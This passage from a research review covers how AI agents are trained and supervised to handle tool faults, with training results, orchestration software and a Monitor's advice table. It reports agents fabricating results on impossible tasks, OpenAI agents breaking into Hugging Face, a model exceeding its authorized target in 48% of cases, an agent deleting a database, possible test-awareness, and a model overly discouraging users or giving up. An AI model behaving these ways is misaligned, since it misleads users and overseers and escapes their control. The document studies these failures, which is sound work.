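3. Training begins without noise. Whenever the success rates with and without a type of noise are less than 5 percentage points apart, the program makes that noise more frequent and more difficult.

The method also scores noisy and clean attempts in separate groups. An attempt's influence on training depends on how its reward compares with others in its group:

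```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose 80% of clean attempts and 20% of noisy attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rewards in each group then have a standard deviation of 0.4. A clean success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5, and a noisy one gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2. If all the attempts were in one group, each success would get 1. Separate groups therefore make the model learn more from a rare success under difficult conditions than from a routine one.

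The table shows average success rates on retail tasks. "Ordinary training" is the method Chen, Cai and colleagues built on, without the noise.

| Model | Training | Without noise | With noise | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 35.3% | 24.1% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 46.5% | 31.8% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | Noisy | 47.6% | 36.4% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | None added | 49.1% | 31.1% | 63% |
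| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 58.6% | 37.7% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | Noisy | 60.3% | 43.2% | 72% |

Ordinary training made the smaller model much more capable, but the share of its score that it retained stayed at 68%. Noisy training raised that share to 76%. The larger model followed the same pattern, though it retained slightly less than the smaller one at every stage. This is some of the clearest evidence that capability and robustness can change separately.

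Part of the gain may have come from handling vague users better, since the test combined both sources of noise. Several of the same researchers built the noisy benchmark, and the types of noise in training may resemble those in the test. The results don't show how well the models would handle kinds of fault absent from their training.

#### The cost on tasks without faults

Models scored slightly higher on clean tasks after noisy training than after ordinary training in all six areas that Chen, Cai and colleagues tested. But they also wrote more after noisy training. On clean retail tasks, Qwen3-8B's output was about twice as long, which takes more time and costs more money.

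Too much noise during training was harmful. When the researchers added noise to every training attempt, Qwen3-8B completed 14.75% of clean food-delivery tasks, compared with 21.25% after training without noise. It even did worse on noisy tasks (13.25% compared with 16.00%). A model that rarely succeeds gets little information about what success looks like, so it probably needs clean attempts to learn the task itself.

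The gains in *Bench2Robust* were smaller. Reinforcement learning with faults raised Qwen3-4B's score on held-out retail tasks with faults from 20.1% to 26.4% and left its score without faults almost unchanged (64.3% and 64.5%). Qwen3-8B gained 4.1 points with faults and lost 1.5 without them. The training helped only slightly on other kinds of tasks, adding 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on function calling.

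Giving the untrained 4B model notes raised its score under faults more than training did. The notes listed alternative tools, rules for when to retry or stop, and how often earlier runs had recovered from each error. The score rose to 36.9% with notes alone and 40.8% with both notes and training. But the researchers updated these recovery rates after each task using the benchmark's result for whether the agent had succeeded, which a deployed agent would often lack.

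*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) deals with errors the model itself causes, such as a call with invalid arguments. When an attempt fails, the method adds a diagnosis of the error and has the model try several times to continue from there. Qwen3-8B's error-recovery rate rose by 5.7 percentage points, and its overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%.

#### Training to admit failure

Most of this training rewards finishing the task, which is a problem when the task is impossible. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues included training tasks with every route blocked, where the agent should have stopped and asked for help. They gave no reward for stopping because they worried that the model would learn to give up on tasks it could solve. An agent that reported the problem therefore earned no more reward than one that carried on and made something up, unless the second agent was penalized for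 repeating the same call.

The gains in completed tasks are therefore weak evidence of honesty. A model could learn to recover more often and still fabricate when it fails, as Claude Haiku did in about half of those cases. To reward honest reports, the training software would have to identify which tasks are impossible. That is easy when the researchers have blocked the tools, but much harder with real tools.

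In 2025, published training methods rarely covered error states. By late 2026 several did, though most of the results come from open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These results don't show how companies train their leading models. Any agent that practices with real tools will also encounter some errors, even if its developers didn't plan for them.

### Handling faults outside the model

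The software around a model can take over some of the fault handling. In the MCP-Injector experiment, agents built with the LangChain framework completed 95% to 97% of the runs that included faults, compared with 88% to 95% for OpenAI's Agents SDK. LangChain agents also lost less of their score. Iannillo and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the statistical evidence was borderline and the frameworks differed in how many tool calls they made. Agents built with a third framework encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain.

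Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, went further and built software that chooses a response for each type of fault. It retries after a timeout, repairs malformed arguments and fetches out-of-date information again. It completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for software that only retried. When each could make just one recovery attempt, the gap widened, with completion rates of 94.0% and 85.3%. The main test was a simulation with predictable tools, and the researchers designed both the faults and the software that had to recognize them, so real results would probably be worse.

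The Monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built, a stronger model supervising the agent, worked from similar rules:

| Fault | What the Monitor advised |
|---|---|
| Timeout, network error or locked database | Retry once or twice, then switch tools or report the problem |
| Permission or login error | Don't retry; use another source or report the problem |
| Not found | Look for the correct name, and don't invent the contents |
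| Malformed or partial data | Retry once, then treat the data as unavailable |

The Monitor helped the weakest models most. Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 33% to 55%, while DeepSeek-V4's rose only about 6 points. Claude Haiku's share fell 5.7 points with the Monitor, but its fabrication rate also fell 6.9 points. A weaker model with good supervision can therefore handle faults better than its unsupervised score suggests.

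Common software doesn't yet offer much of this help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of widely used programs for running models and routing requests to them. None rewrote failed tool results or added an explanation, so the model received the tool's original message.

### Who measures error states?

*Same Error, Different Recovery* also lists several benchmarks that test tool failures. Some inject failures, including the one by Zhu and colleagues and Gaia2, which gives each tool a random chance of failing. MCP-Atlas uses live services, which produce real errors such as rate limits. These benchmarks and the experiments above make it hard to argue that researchers rarely measure error states. Many popular benchmarks still report a single score from runs in which the tools are supposed to work.

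None of the controlled experiments in this section included the strongest models of December 2026. Some evidence about those models comes from their developers, whose tests measure somewhat different things.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

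This is a large improvement in the kind of failure that occurred at PocketOS, where an agent responded to a login problem by deleting a database. But an agent can stay within its permitted scope and still invent a result instead of reporting a failure. The comparison also can't separate the effect of greater capability from that of safety training, because GPT-6 Astra differs from its predecessor in both.

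A rate of zero also means less if a test has few cases or very similar ones. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, which matters because a model may do well on a familiar kind of scenario without having learned the general lesson. OpenAI advised readers to consider signs that the model knew it was being tested, since the model might behave differently in real use.

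Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 and takes fewer risky actions on its own initiative. It also rates its more capable Opus and Mythos models as better aligned than Sonnet 5, so among these models, greater capability went with better behavior. These measures are broad, and a model that hallucinates less in general may still treat a truncated table as complete. Sonnet 5 was also slightly more likely to discourage users excessively. Developers who train agents to report failure will similarly have to watch for agents that give up on tasks they could have finished.
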